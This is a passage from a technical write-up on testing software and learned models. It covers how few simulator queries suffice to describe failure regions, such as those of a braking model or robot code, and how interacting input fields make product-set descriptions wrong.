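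The number of relevant fields found can therefore vary widely with the reference. Of ASTAA's bugs, 42% needed only one bad value in one field, and another 22% needed changes to several fields of a single message. If the reference were the ordinary message, the search would find only the changed fields and miss the rest of the 10 to 14 that the full conditions often involve.

A second reference solves this. The tester keeps the sun at 10, takes every other value from a new scene and runs the combined scene. If the new scene has fog at 20, the combined scene passes, and halving between it and the seed finds the fog field. The search then takes 15 queries, one more than with a good reference from the start. If the new scene has fog at 90, the combined scene fails, and the tester loses one query and can try another new scene.

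Each random reference scene has a 41% chance of failing to reveal that fog matters, so using four leaves a 2.7% chance of missing it. A field is harder to find when few of its values prevent failure. If the car could stop in time at only six of the 101 fog values, the tester would need 49 random references for a 95% chance of detecting that fog matters. But leaving fog out would then do little harm, because an otherwise correct description would still have a precision of 94%.

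### Several failure regions

A field's list of failing values can have gaps, so a product set can still describe the failure region of a model that fails in thin and thick fog but not in between. A single product set is not enough when failures have separate causes in different fields.

Suppose the braking model also fails whenever speed is at least 90 and road wetness is at least 70, regardless of fog and sun. One scene, with thick fog, a low sun, a slow car and a dry road, fails because of its fog and sun. Another, with thin fog, a high sun, a fast car and a wet road, fails because of its speed and wetness. Replacing the first scene's fog and speed with the second's gives a scene with thin fog, a low sun, a fast car and a dry road. The model passes on this scene, but it would have to fail if the failing scenes formed a product set.

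Hutchison and colleagues say HPSL was designed for faults of this kind. Their example is bug 104, from a self-driving cargo vehicle that travels in convoys. The bug occurs under several separate conditions on two decimal fields and also requires certain values in three integer fields and four true-or-false fields. They describe HPSL as a binary tree search but don't explain how the tree joins several product sets. The following construction joins them, though the original may work differently.

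Once the tester has found the region with fog at least 60 and sun at most 20, the remaining scenes fall into two groups, one with fog below 60 and the other with fog at least 60 and sun above 20. Each group is a product set, so any hybrid of a seed and a reference from the same group also belongs to that group and stays outside the region already described. The tester looks for a new failing seed in each group, runs the whole procedure there, and splits the group further if it contains another region. The splits form a tree, and the description lists the product sets found along its branches.

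For the braking model, this finds the speed-and-wetness region twice, once in each group, and the tester has to notice that the two descriptions can be merged. Most of the queries go to finding the new seeds. The second region fills about 3% of each group, so the tester needs about 90 random scenes per group for a 95% chance of hitting it, more than twice as many queries as it took to describe the first region. In a group with no more failures, the tester can only keep looking until the query budget runs out.

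A seed that lies in two failure regions at once causes a subtler error. Suppose fog and a low sun together cause a collision, as do high speed and a wet road. The seed has all four conditions and the reference has none. The halving finds the fields of only one region, say speed and wetness. When the tester then tries other speeds in the seed, they all fail because of the fog and low sun, so speed appears irrelevant. The tester can avoid this by trying the values in the reference instead, with its speed and wetness first set to the seed's values. That scene fails only because of those two fields. If there is only one failure region and it is a product set, both starting points give the same lists of failing values, so the tester can use the modified reference in either case.

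### Group testing and delta debugging

The search for relevant fields is a form of group testing, which began in the 1940s as a plan for screening army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from several people and tests the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, and a positive result leads to tests on smaller groups. In product set learning, the fields correspond to the people, and the blocking fields correspond to the infected people. Mixing the samples corresponds to copying a group of values from the reference into the seed. The resulting hybrid passes if the group contains at least one blocking field and fails otherwise.

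This correspondence shows how much room for improvement there is. Even if a tester knew that either one or two of the 64 fields were blocking, there would be 64 + 2,016 = 2,080 possibilities. Eleven yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2,048, so any method would need at least 12 queries in the worst case. Product set learning used 14, without knowing the number of blocking fields in advance. It saves queries only when blocking fields are rare, because at seven queries each, ten of them would take 70 queries, more than testing all 64 fields singly.

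Delta debugging, which Katz and colleagues used to cut the Husky rover's log to a single message, addresses nearly the same problem but starts from the passing reference. It treats the 64 differences as changes to the reference and looks for a small set of them that makes it fail. The standard version first applies each half of the changes on its own. If neither half causes the failure, it divides the changes into quarters, applies each quarter alone, and then applies everything except one quarter. Whenever the failure still occurs without some of the changes, it discards them. It repeats this with smaller pieces until removing any single remaining change would make the failure disappear.

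On the braking scenes this takes 38 queries, even if the tester never runs the same hybrid twice. A piece causes a collision only if it contains both the fog and the sun, so many of the queries test pieces that cannot fail. But the final guarantee, that every remaining change is necessary, holds for a failure region of any shape. Delta debugging also works on a log, where the tester can delete a message but may have nothing sensible to put in its place.

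Katz and colleagues point out that shortening the log first speeds up the later steps, because a short log replays faster and has fewer fields to search. Delta debugging alone would find only that fog at 80 and sun at 10 together cause the collision. It wouldn't try other values, such as fog at 79, so it can't supply the ranges that a description needs.

A tester who can't run new tests has to find the cause of a failure from old results. One failing scene with 64 fields leaves 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples of values as possible causes, and a passing scene rules out only the combinations it contains. Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024) work on this problem for conventional software. They object that existing methods mostly ignore what test engineers know about the system and don't estimate how likely each remaining combination is to be the cause. Their Bayesian method, BayesFLo, aims to use that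 knowledge and estimate those probabilities. Product set learning doesn't assign probabilities to the combinations. This matters less when the tester can settle the question with a few more runs, but it would be a real weakness if each run took a day or the budget ran out halfway through the search.

### Results on robot software

Vernaza and colleagues support their method with a theoretical analysis and experiments on coded software. They report that it is efficient when few fields are relevant, which agrees with the seven queries per relevant field in the braking example. In the experiments, the method was more reliable than the basic decision tree. It needed no parameter tuning, and its output was usable without further processing.

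A rough calculation suggests why a tree that learns from random tests would struggle with a rare fault. Suppose the failure region limits three of the 64 fields to a tenth of their range each. Three thousand random tests would contain about three failures. In any one irrelevant field, three random values have a 2.8% chance of lying within a tenth of the range of each other. With 61 irrelevant fields, one or two would therefore look as decisive as the three real ones. Product set learning could start from any one of the three failures. Given a reference that blocks in all three fields, it would need 21 queries to find them and at most 30 more to try an 11-value dictionary in each.

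Hutchison and colleagues compared HPSL with their newer decision trees, which also choose their own queries, and the trees described all but two of the bugs more accurately. One exception was bug 104, where they suspect that nine fields were too many for the trees. The comparison covers only the search for failing values. Hutchison and colleagues considered HPSL's field search so efficient that they reused it in the new method, and they left the effort it takes out of the results for both methods. They also simplified each bug to a small Python function that reproduced the faulty condition, so every query gave an immediate and consistent answer.

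Outside such experiments, ASTAA could use the method only on systems that allowed replay. According to Hutchison and colleagues, ASTAA found more than half of its bugs by testing a subsystem separately, and many of these were reachable from the inputs of the whole system. The bug that Vernaza and colleagues describe in detail was one of them.

Replay works well for a component that takes an input and returns an output, such as a route planner or a coordinate converter. It works badly for a component in a control loop, such as a learned braking model, because the component's actions affect later sensor readings. If a change to the fog makes the car brake later, the rest of the recorded log no longer matches what the sensors would record. The tester has to run the full simulation again for each query, so the 42 queries of the braking example take considerably more computation than 42 replays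 of a one-message log.

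## How the number of queries grows with input dimension

The braking simulator has 64 fields. A more detailed simulator that also sets the position, speed and colour of every other vehicle could have thousands. "Input dimension" usually means the total number of fields, d, but the number of queries also depends on k, the number of relevant fields, and m, the number of values the tester tries in each field. In the braking example, d is 64, k is 2 and m is 11.

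### Many fields, few of them relevant

The halving search takes log₂ d queries, rounded up, to find a blocking field among d fields, and one more to check whether any are left. Finding k blocking fields therefore takes k(⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1) queries. For the braking model, which has 64 fields, two of them blocking, that is 2 × (6 + 1) = 14 queries. The simulator has 65,536 (2¹⁶) fields, 1,024 times as many, and finding two blocking fields there takes 2 × (16 + 1) = 34 queries, 20 more than for the braking model.

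| Fields (d) | Halving, k = 2 | Halving, k = 5 | Halving, k = 14 | One field at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14 | 35 | 98 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 22 | 55 | 154 | 1,024 |
| 65,536 | 34 | 85 | 238 | 65,536 |

Noise adds little to this growth. By the repetition formula given earlier, a 34-query search needs only about 16% more repeats per query than a 14-query search.

No other method could do much better. Suppose the tester knows that exactly k of the d fields are blocking. There are C(d, k) = d!/(k!(d − k)!) sets of k fields, and the tester has to identify the right one from the answers. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers. If 2^q is smaller than C(d, k), two sets must produce the same sequence, and a tester who gets that sequence can't tell which set is right. Any method therefore needs at least log₂ C(d, k) queries in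 the worst case.

If 2 of 64 fields are blocking, there are 2,016 possible sets, so the minimum is 11 queries. (The earlier figure of 12 also allowed for a single blocking field.) For 2 of 65,536 fields, the minimum is 31 and halving needs 34. The gap is wider for larger k. For 5 of 64 fields, the minimum is 23 and halving needs 35. Because C(d, k) is at least (d/k)^k, halving exceeds the minimum by at most about k(log₂ k + 1) queries, however many fields the simulator has.

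This minimum applies only when each run returns just a yes-or-no answer. If the simulator also reports a number, such as how far from the obstacle the car stopped, one run can provide much more information.

### What each assumption saves

Once the tester knows the relevant fields, the number of tests depends only on k and m. For a product set, the tester tries each value of each field separately, which takes k·m tests, or 22 for two fields with 11 values each and 55 for five. (The earlier count of 20 left out the seed's own values.) If the fields can interact in any way, each of the m^k combinations may pass or fail regardless of the others, so the tester has to run all of them, which takes 121 tests for two fields and 161,051 for five.

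If a list can contain any selection of values, no method can use fewer queries than the product set method, which Hutchison and colleagues criticize for trying every value. In the braking example, the seed and the reference leave 18 values undecided. Each may or may not be on its list, so there are 2¹⁸ possibilities and the tester needs at least 18 queries, which is how many the method uses. To use fewer, the tester has to assume more, for example that the failing values form one unbroken range.

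Some weaker assumptions also keep the number of queries small for two fields. Suppose fog and sun interact, but thicker fog or a lower sun never makes a scene safer. The tester starts with fog at 100 and sun at 100. If that scene fails, every lower sun at the same fog fails too, so the tester moves to fog at 90. If it passes, every thinner fog at the same sun passes too, so the tester moves to sun at 90. Each query settles one of the 22 fog and sun values, so 21 queries are enough to map the whole region, whatever the shape of its edge, which is about the same number as for a product set.

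With five fields, the tester could repeat the same walk for each of the 1,331 settings of the other three fields, which takes up to 27,951 queries. That is about a sixth as many as trying every input, but about 500 times as many as a product set requires.

### Boxes

When the fields are continuous and each failing list is a single range, the product set is a box with up to two faces for each relevant field, one at the lower limit and one at the upper. The tester finds a face by moving one field out from the seed and repeatedly halving the gap between a failing and a passing value. If the field's range has length R and the tester wants the limit to within δ, each face takes about log₂(R/δ) queries, or 2k log₂(R/δ) for a box with every possible face. Finding a limit to within one unit on a range of 100 takes seven queries. Ten times the precision takes three or four more queries per face, while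 ten times as many dictionary values would take ten times as many queries.

The box assumption also lets the tester find relevant fields that a random reference hides. The tester uses two references, one with every field at its minimum and one with every field at its maximum. A field with a lower limit blocks in the first, and a field with an upper limit blocks in the second, so every relevant field blocks in at least one.

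For the braking model, one query confirms that the all-minimum scene passes, six find the fog field, and one confirms that no other field blocks. With the all-maximum scene, another eight queries find the sun field. Locating the two limits takes at most 14 more, for a total of at most 30. The range search in the previous section took 28, but it relied on a reference that happened to block in both fields. However, a scene with every field at its extreme resembles nothing on a real road, so the simulator may reject it, and a learned model may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the seed.

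### Results from learning theory

Learning theorists call a method attribute-efficient if irrelevant fields, which they call attributes, add little to the number of queries it needs. *Learning in the Presence of Finitely or Infinitely Many Irrelevant Attributes* (Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone, 1991) extends the question to infinitely many irrelevant fields. The results in this part are theorems and derivations, none of them tested on coded software or a trained model.

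Attribute-efficient learning doesn't require a product set. Suppose a system has 34 on-off switches and failure depends on at most three of them, in any way. The covering array that Kuhn and colleagues describe contains every three-way combination in 33 tests. The tester runs them all, picks one that fails and one that passes, and does a binary search between them to find one relevant switch in at most six queries. The tester then looks for two tests that agree on that switch but have different results. Another switch must explain the difference, and a binary search between those two tests finds it. The tester finds any third relevant switch in the same way.

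The tester can stop once every two tests that agree on the known switches also have the same result. If a relevant switch were still missing, some pair would differ, because the array contains every setting of the three relevant switches. The total is at most 33 + 3 × 6 = 51 queries for a system with 17 billion settings, and the search doesn't need a failing seed. For fields with m values, the number of queries grows roughly as m^k log d. This is logarithmic in the number of fields, d, but exponential in k, because the method allows any interaction among the k relevant fields. The guarantee no longer holds if failure depends on four switches.

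More powerful kinds of query can further reduce the number of queries needed. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes six kinds: membership (which a simulator run answers), equivalence, subset, superset, disjointness and exhaustiveness. A subset query tests whether every input in a proposed region belongs to the unknown set, and an equivalence query tests whether a proposed description of the whole set is correct.

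Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024), in *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, study a query similar to the subset query. The learner has a pool of n unlabelled inputs and asks whether all the pool inputs in some region have a given label. They show that if the failing inputs form a box in d dimensions, the learner can label the whole pool correctly with on the order of d log n such questions. To locate each face of the box, the learner asks questions such as "do all the scenes with fog below 50 pass?", choosing each threshold so that the answer halves the number of positions where the face could be. A box has 2d faces, so this takes about 2d log₂ n questions, or around 2,560 for 64 fields and a million scenes. The same order of growth holds for a single field whose failing values form d separate intervals.

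Their general theorem is stated in terms of VC dimension, so here d means the largest number of inputs that a class of possible regions can label in every possible way, a measure of how flexible the class is. For any class with VC dimension d, on the order of d log n region queries are enough, and the query regions can come from a family with VC dimension at most 6d. Much simpler families don't suffice in general, because for some classes, a learner whose query regions come from a family with VC dimension (d − 2)/3 or less needs a number of queries that grows as a power of n.

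There are two obstacles to using these results in testing. First, answering a region query usually takes more than one simulator run, because the tester has to run every pool scene in the region, or run a sample and risk missing a rare failure. Second, an algorithm that makes few queries can still need a lot of computation. The general algorithm of Kontonis and colleagues optimizes over the whole class of candidate regions, which is usually exponentially large, although their algorithm for boxes is efficient.

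One result that needs only ordinary queries is about counterfactuals, which are inputs that differ from a given input in a few fields and get the opposite answer. For example, a tester might want the smallest set of changes that turns a passing scene into a collision. The obvious search changes each field on its own, then each pair of fields, and so on. If the worst value for each field is known, finding a failure that needs two changes takes up to 2,080 queries with 64 fields and up to about 2.1 billion with 65,536.

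*A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that avoids this growth for monotone models. A model is monotone if each field's values can be ordered so that moving up the order can only push the answer one way, as in the fog and sun walk above. The algorithm finds the nearest counterfactuals with S^O(Δ) · log d queries. Δ is the number of fields that have to change, and S is the sensitivity, the largest number of fields in any one input that could each flip the answer alone. For the braking model, S is 2. The O hides a constant, so the formula shows how the number of queries grows but not the actual number.

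The algorithm works as if it were following a decision tree for the model, but builds only the branches it needs. An input follows one path through the tree, and the model's answer depends only on the fields tested along that path. If one change is enough to flip the answer, it must be in one of those fields, so the algorithm doesn't need to try the rest. A second change must be in a field on the new path, and so on for Δ steps. For a monotone model, the path length depends on S and not on d.

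Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. They show separately that a search needs on the order of d queries if each new query differs from an earlier one in a single field, even when the model depends on only one field. This limit doesn't apply to halving, because halving swaps dozens of fields at once.

Their result covers some regions that aren't product sets, such as failure whenever fog and speed add up to more than 120. It doesn't cover regions where a field causes failures only in the middle of its range, which a product set can easily describe.

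### How many fields matter in practice

All these methods are cheap only if k is small. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the robot software that ASTAA tested. Hutchison and colleagues reviewed more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. Three of them classified each bug separately and then settled their disagreements. They recorded how much of the ordinary message traffic a tester had to alter to trigger the bug, where the reports had enough detail:

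| What had to change | Once | Repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| One field | 61 bugs | 5 bugs |
| Several fields in one type of message | 32 bugs | 6 bugs |
| Fields in several types of message | 0 bugs | 1 bug |

The 61 bugs that needed one bad value in one field are the 42% mentioned earlier, and the 32 below them are another 22%. About 5% needed no alteration and were typically configuration errors, such as a library call that used an outdated format. Based on these numbers, k looks very small.

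The table counts only changes to ordinary messages. A full description also has to include the conditions that those messages already meet, which is why the bugs often had 10 to 14 constrained fields. One robotic vehicle could break its speed limit only in reverse, because the code compared the speed with the limit without taking the speed's absolute value. If the vehicle is already reversing, a single bad speed triggers the bug, but a correct description has to include the direction too.

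Some bugs depend on conditions outside the message that carries the bad value. Of the 133 bugs the team could classify, 74 appeared only when other messages accompanied the bad one, either to start the system or to keep it running until the fault showed.

The number of changes determines how hard it is to find a failing seed by altering live messages, as ASTAA does. A generator that builds messages from scratch has to satisfy every condition. If there are 14 conditions and each holds for half of all values, one random message in 16,384 will satisfy them all. If each holds for a tenth of values, only one in 100 trillion will.

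The number of conditions determines how many queries it takes to describe the region. If 14 of the 64 fields are relevant, halving takes up to 98 queries, so the tester would do better to check all 64 fields one at a time. Trying the dictionary values takes another 140 queries, as calculated in the previous section. This is manageable only because the region is assumed to be a product set, which lets the tester try each field's values separately instead of searching the roughly 380 trillion combinations of 14 fields with 11 values each.

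Another reason for caution about the 42% is that ASTAA looks for bugs by altering ordinary messages, so it would probably have missed a bug that needed many simultaneous alterations. The figure describes only the bugs that this kind of search finds, and the ones it misses may well be more complicated.

The study also suggests how often input fields interact. The team judged that checks on single fields, such as rejecting "not a number" or an out-of-range value, would have prevented 58 bugs. Another 40 needed checks that compare several fields, such as whether an array's stated size equals its width times its height. Neither kind of check would have prevented the remaining 14. So for about a third of these 112 bugs, which values are safe in one field probably depends on another field. This is only a rough guide to the shape of the failure regions, because a check that prevents a bug may also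 reject safe inputs.

A condition in code depends only on the fields it tests, but in a typical neural network, each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of many or all of the fields, so almost any field can change the output in some scene. Under the strict definition of relevance, k could then be close to d. Most of those fields might matter only in borderline scenes, in which case a description that left them out would lose little precision or recall. Parashar and colleagues summarized many failures of a learned robot-arm controller by the positions of a camera and a can, although the scenes had 19 fields. This is encouraging, but it is only one controller, and the bug counts from coded robots can't show how common such cases are.

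### When every field matters a little

At the opposite extreme, a failure can depend equally on every input field. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (Moran and Morato, 2026) includes a structural reliability problem with 40 random variables, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The system fails when their sum exceeds 40 + 3 × 0.2 × √40, or about 43.8, which happens for about two in a thousand inputs. Because all 40 variables are equally relevant, identifying the relevant ones does not narrow the search. With the rest at their means, a single variable would have to rise from 1 to about 4.8, or 19 standard deviations, to cause a failure.

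The usual alternative is to fit a surrogate model to all the fields together and use it to decide where to test next. Many surrogates rely on nearby inputs behaving alike, which helps less as fields are added. With two fields that each run from 0 to 1, the distance between random inputs averages 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are close and others far apart. With 64 such fields, the average is 3.26 but the standard deviation is still only 0.24, so almost all pairs are about equally far apart.

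For the braking model, the distances also mostly reflect irrelevant inputs. Fog and sun contribute only 2/64, or 3%, of the average squared distance. Two scenes with identical fog and sun but random values elsewhere are about 3.21 apart, compared with 3.26 for two entirely random scenes. If a method predicts from the nearest tested scenes, fog would therefore have little effect on which scenes it uses.

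A Gaussian process, the surrogate in most of this work, can correct for this in principle. It predicts the output for an untested input, and the uncertainty of that prediction, from the tested inputs, giving more weight to closer ones. Each field has its own length-scale, roughly the distance over which the output stays similar. A very long length-scale makes the model ignore the field, so with the right length-scales a Gaussian process would treat the braking model as a two-field problem. But it has to estimate all 64 length-scales from the same few runs it uses to learn the failure region.

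Moran and Morato compared 11 rules for choosing the next query on the 40-variable problem, with 15 random starts for each. For the first 75 or so queries, the error in the estimated failure probability stayed near 100% under every rule because the surrogate hadn't yet found the failure region. The best rule needed an average of 132 queries to bring the error down to 7%. The worst averaged 444, with runs that hadn't reached 7% by the 500-query limit counted as 501.

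With some rules the error fell and then rose again, which Moran and Morato attribute mainly to the length-scales. A rule that concentrates on the estimated boundary clusters its queries densely there, and the fitting procedure shortens the length-scales to match the clusters. The surrogate then generalizes worse to the parts of the failure region with few queries. The failures also lie at the edge of the input distribution, where little data constrains the model.

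Even so, 132 queries is a good result compared with random testing, which would need about 100,000 runs to estimate the same probability with a standard error of 7%. But a tester who knew that the output was a weighted sum, and could read its numerical value, could solve for the 41 unknowns with 41 queries. An accurate failure probability is also a weaker result than an accurate region, because inputs that the surrogate misclassifies as failing can cancel out failing inputs that it misses.

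Mapping the region itself is called level set estimation, which means finding all inputs where some score is above a threshold. Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, report that better length-scale settings can greatly reduce the difficulty of modelling many dimensions, but that two difficulties remain. The search space for the next query grows exponentially with the number of fields, and the time to compute the surrogate's predictions grows with the cube of the number of queries, so twice as many queries take eight times as long.

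TRLSE keeps several small boxes and fits a separate surrogate in each. Each box moves to where its surrogate predicts a score closest to the threshold. It grows while the threshold seems to pass through it and shrinks otherwise. When a box becomes too small, the method discards it and uses a surrogate of the whole space to place a new one, favouring inputs whose predicted scores are uncertain or near the threshold.

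Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, tested TRLSE against their own method, ATLAS, on three standard formulas with 10, 50 and 100 fields. Each method had 650 queries, and they set the threshold so that 5% of inputs counted as failing. ATLAS sends half of its guided queries to the predicted boundary and half to the predicted interior. It spends another 112 queries on random inputs that measure the surrogate's errors, and trains a second model to correct them. The recall of the learned regions was:

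| Formula | Method | 10 fields | 50 fields | 100 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | ATLAS | 64% | 62% | 21% |
| Ackley | TRLSE | 59% | 27% | 10% |
| Rastrigin | ATLAS | 51% | 39% | 19% |
| Rastrigin | TRLSE | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| Rosenbrock | ATLAS | 79% | 19% | 41% |
| Rosenbrock | TRLSE | 58% | 11% | 0% |

At 100 fields, both methods miss most of the failing inputs on all three formulas, although recall doesn't fall steadily in every row. The precision of ATLAS there is 53% to 61%, so roughly four or five of every ten inputs that it predicts to fail would pass. The methods have trouble learning the shape of the failing regions, even though a first failure is easy to find because one random input in 20 fails. On the Rastrigin formula with 100 fields, the correction step raised recall from 0.2% to 20% when 50 of the 650 queries went to correcting errors.

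Gibson and colleagues also applied ATLAS to trained image classifiers. To avoid searching over pixels, they searched the inputs of an image generator, a shorter list of numbers that the generator turns into a picture. In their main results, with 650 queries for each pair of true and mistaken classes, ATLAS found an average of 115 to 203 misclassified images per pair, depending on the classifier, while random search found 1 to 15. Two existing attack methods found more misclassified images than ATLAS, though one covered a narrower range and the other produced tighter clusters. Nobody knows the full failure region of these classifiers, so the recall is unknown. The generator's input numbers also have no names, so the tester gets failing images and a surrogate that predicts more of them, but not a readable description of when the classifier fails.

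## How interacting fields make a product description wrong

Product sets take few queries to describe because the tester tries each field's values separately, keeping every other field at the seed's value. If the failing values of one field depend on the value of another, combining the separate results gives an incorrect description. The tester still gets a short, readable rule, but can't tell from the rule alone that it is wrong.

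### The exchange condition

A region is a product set if and only if swapping field values between any two failing inputs always produces another failing input. One direction is the swapping property described earlier. If the region is a product set, any mixture of two failing inputs contains only listed values, so it must also fail.

For the other direction, suppose that exchanges always yield failures, and let each field's list contain every value that the field takes in some failing input. Consider any combination of listed values, such as fog at 73, sun at 11 and speed at 40. Some failing input has fog at 73, and another has sun at 11. Copying the sun value from the second into the first gives a new failing input, by assumption. Copying in the speed value from a failing input with speed at 40 gives another. Repeating this for every field produces the chosen combination, so that combination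 fails. The region therefore contains every combination of listed values, which makes it a product set.

A tester who has two failing scenes can therefore rule out every product set with one more query, if exchanging a field's value between them gives a scene the model handles correctly. Suppose the braking model now fails when speed × fog exceeds 5,000, with both on a scale of 0 to 100 and no other field relevant. The scenes (speed 100, fog 55) and (speed 55, fog 100) both fail, since the product is 5,500. Giving the first scene the second one's speed yields (speed 55, fog 55), where the product is 3,025 and the car stops in time, so no product set fits all three results.

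Pairs of failing scenes that are extreme in opposite fields, like the two above, are much more likely to reveal the interaction than random pairs. If the tester picks two failing scenes at random from this region, there is only a 27% chance that at least one of the two possible exchanges passes. The tester would need ten random pairs, or twenty queries, for a 95% chance of noticing the interaction.

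Some interactions are nearly impossible to catch this way. In the cargo vehicle software that Hutchison and colleagues studied, bug 27 occurred whenever two fields were not the sine and cosine of the same angle. The inputs (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8) both trigger the bug, and exchanging their values can give (0.6, 0.8), which doesn't. But the passing inputs form a circle, so a random exchange will almost never produce one. Neither the product set method nor the newer decision trees described this bug.

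A failed exchange could mean that fields interact within one region, or that the two scenes come from separate regions with different causes, like the fog-and-sun and speed-and-wetness failures described earlier. If the simulator is noisy, the tester should repeat all three runs before concluding anything.

### A worked example: speed times fog

Rules of this form are common in code. Hutchison and colleagues give the example of a two-dimensional array that causes a fault when its width times its height exceeds the memory limit. They note that neither a product set nor an ordinary decision tree can easily represent such a rule.

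For the braking model, the first step is to find how much of the speed-fog square fails. At a given speed s, the failing fog values run from 5,000/s up to 100, and no fog value fails unless s is above 50. The failing area is therefore

∫ (100 − 5,000/s) ds from 50 to 100 = 5,000 − 5,000 ln 2 ≈ 1,534

out of 10,000.

Starting from the seed (100, 100), the tester keeps the speed at 100 and lowers the fog until the failures stop at 50. Lowering the speed with fog at 100 gives the same limit. The resulting description is "both above 50", a square with an area of 50 × 50 = 2,500. Every failing scene lies inside the square, so recall is 100%, but the failing scenes cover only 1,534 of the 2,500, so precision is 61%.

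From the seed (75, 75), the failures stop at 5,000/75 ≈ 66.7 in both fields. "Both above 66.7" covers 33.3 × 33.3 ≈ 1,111. The only passing scenes inside are in a small corner where speed is between 66.7 and 75 and fog is below 5,000/s. The area of that corner is

5,000 ln(75/66.7) − 66.7 × 8.3 ≈ 33.

Precision is therefore 1,078/1,111 = 97%, and recall is 1,078/1,534 = 70%.

| Seed (speed, fog) | Description | Precision | Recall |
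|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) | both above 50 | 61% | 100% |
| (75, 75) | both above 66.7 | 97% | 70% |
| (100, 55) | speed above 90.9, fog above 50 | 95% | 28% |
| (55, 100) | speed above 50, fog above 90.9 | 95% | 28% |

No choice of seed would solve the problem. The smallest product set that contains every failing scene is "both above 50", so a product set with perfect recall has a precision of at most 61%. The largest one that contains only failing scenes is "both above 70.7", which has a recall of 56%.

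The disagreement between the rows shows that the region isn't a product set, because in a product set a field's failing values are the same whichever failing seed the tester starts from. Conversely, if every failing seed gives the same lists, the region must be a product set. The way the seeds disagree also hints at the cause. When there are two separate regions, seeds from the same region usually agree exactly, and seeds from different regions tend to involve different fields. In this example, the fields are always speed and fog, but the limits shift with the seed.

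Agreement between a few seeds proves much less, especially with a coarse dictionary. If the tester tries only multiples of 10, the seeds (100, 100) and (90, 90) give identical lists, 60 to 100 for both fields. Six of the 25 combinations on those lists pass, including (60, 60). Testing (60, 60) directly is a better use of one query, because it combines the mildest failing value of each field.

### What survives of the search

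Halving between a failing and a passing input still finds a relevant field, because the earlier argument requires only that the failure test is deterministic and so holds for a region of any shape.

When the search stops, it has also shown that the reference fails once the fields it found are set to the seed's values. This too is true for any region. But when fields interact, it no longer follows that the other fields don't matter.

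Suppose the tester starts from the seed (100, 100) and uses (70, 70) as the passing reference, since its product, 4,900, is just under the limit. Replacing the seed's speed gives (70, 100), which fails, and replacing the fog as well gives (70, 70), which passes, so fog is relevant. The search then checks whether fog alone explains the failure by putting the seed's fog into the reference. This gives (70, 100) again, which fails, so the search ends without finding that speed is also relevant. Varying only the fog in the seed then gives the description "fog above 50", whose precision is only 31%.

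In this case the tester already has evidence against the description. The reference has fog at 70, so the description predicts a failure, but the reference passed. With a true product set this contradiction couldn't arise, because fog at 70 wouldn't be on the list, and the value search would confirm that. Skipping the reference's fog value in the value search saves a query but removes a useful check.

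The measured limits are correct only when the other fields keep their seed values. At speed 100, failures begin just above fog 50. The error comes from applying that limit at other speeds.

### When two changes cancel

A more serious problem arises when two changes each have an effect but together have none. Suppose one flag in the simulator mounts the car's camera upside down and another makes the software rotate the picture by 180 degrees. The picture reaches the model upside down when exactly one flag is on. Changing either flag alone turns the picture the other way up, but changing both leaves it as it was.

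Group testing assumes that changing a group of fields has an effect whenever changing at least one of them does. This assumption fails when the effects cancel out. If a tester changes both flags of a failing scene and sees another failure, they may dismiss the whole group, even though it contains the only two fields that matter.

Product set learning can make this mistake too. Suppose the model fails when the picture is upside down and fog is at least 60. The failing seed has an upside-down camera, no rotation and fog at 80. The passing reference has an upright camera, rotation and fog at 20, so its picture is also upside down, but its fog is too thin for a failure. If the two flags are fields 11 and 12, and fog is field 23 as before, each of the six halving queries takes both flags from the same scene. The search finds the fog field. The check then puts fog at 80 into the reference, the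 model fails, and the search stops after seven queries. The description is "fog at least 60", and if each flag is on half the time, the model passes on half of the scenes that fit it.

If the flags had been fields 16 and 17, the second query would have changed one without the other. The search would then have found both flags as well as fog. So the result can depend on how someone happened to order the fields.

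More references help here, as they did with hidden fields. The tester keeps fog at 80 and takes everything else from a new random scene. Half of such scenes have an upright picture and pass, which lets the tester find one flag by halving. The tester then keeps that flag at the seed's value too, and can find the other flag from half of all new scenes. On average, finding both flags takes four new scenes plus the halving queries.

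Cancellation is almost the reverse of interference, a problem in hand-written code that Zeller (1999) describes in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?* In interference, each change to a program works on its own, but applying them all causes a failure. This often happens when programmers merge work done in parallel. A product set can represent simple interference, just as it can represent a collision that happens only when thick fog and a low sun occur together. But it can't represent both cases where exactly one of two flags is on. The Husky rover's crash rule has the same difficulty, because reversing the signs of both x and y leaves their product unchanged.

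### Why greedy decision trees can miss the flags

A decision tree can represent the flag rule by splitting on the camera flag and then splitting each branch on the rotation flag, which makes every leaf correct. But the usual algorithm may not find this tree because it builds greedily, choosing whichever single split helps most at each step.

The usual measure of help is information gain, the reduction in entropy. If a share p of the scenes fails, the entropy is

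H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when half of them fail and 0 when all or none do. Take random scenes in thick fog, with each flag on half the time. Half of the scenes fail, so the entropy is 1 bit. Among scenes with an upside-down camera, the half without rotation fail. Among scenes with an upright camera, the half with rotation fail. The entropy is still 1 bit in both branches, so splitting on the camera flag gains nothing, and neither does splitting on rotation. An algorithm that stops when no split gains information, as the one in Hutchison and colleagues does, would stop here if its only splits were on single fields.

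With a finite number of runs, the gains won't be exactly zero, but the flag that appears most useful will be random. If the two flags are the only relevant ones among 64, the tree starts with one of them only about 3% of the time.

Sampling the flags differently can change this. If each flag is on in only 10% of scenes, 18% of scenes fail. The failure rate is 90% when the camera is upside down and 10% when it is upright, so splitting on the camera flag gains 0.21 bits and a greedy tree would find it. A tester who picks the inputs can deliberately sample the flags this way.

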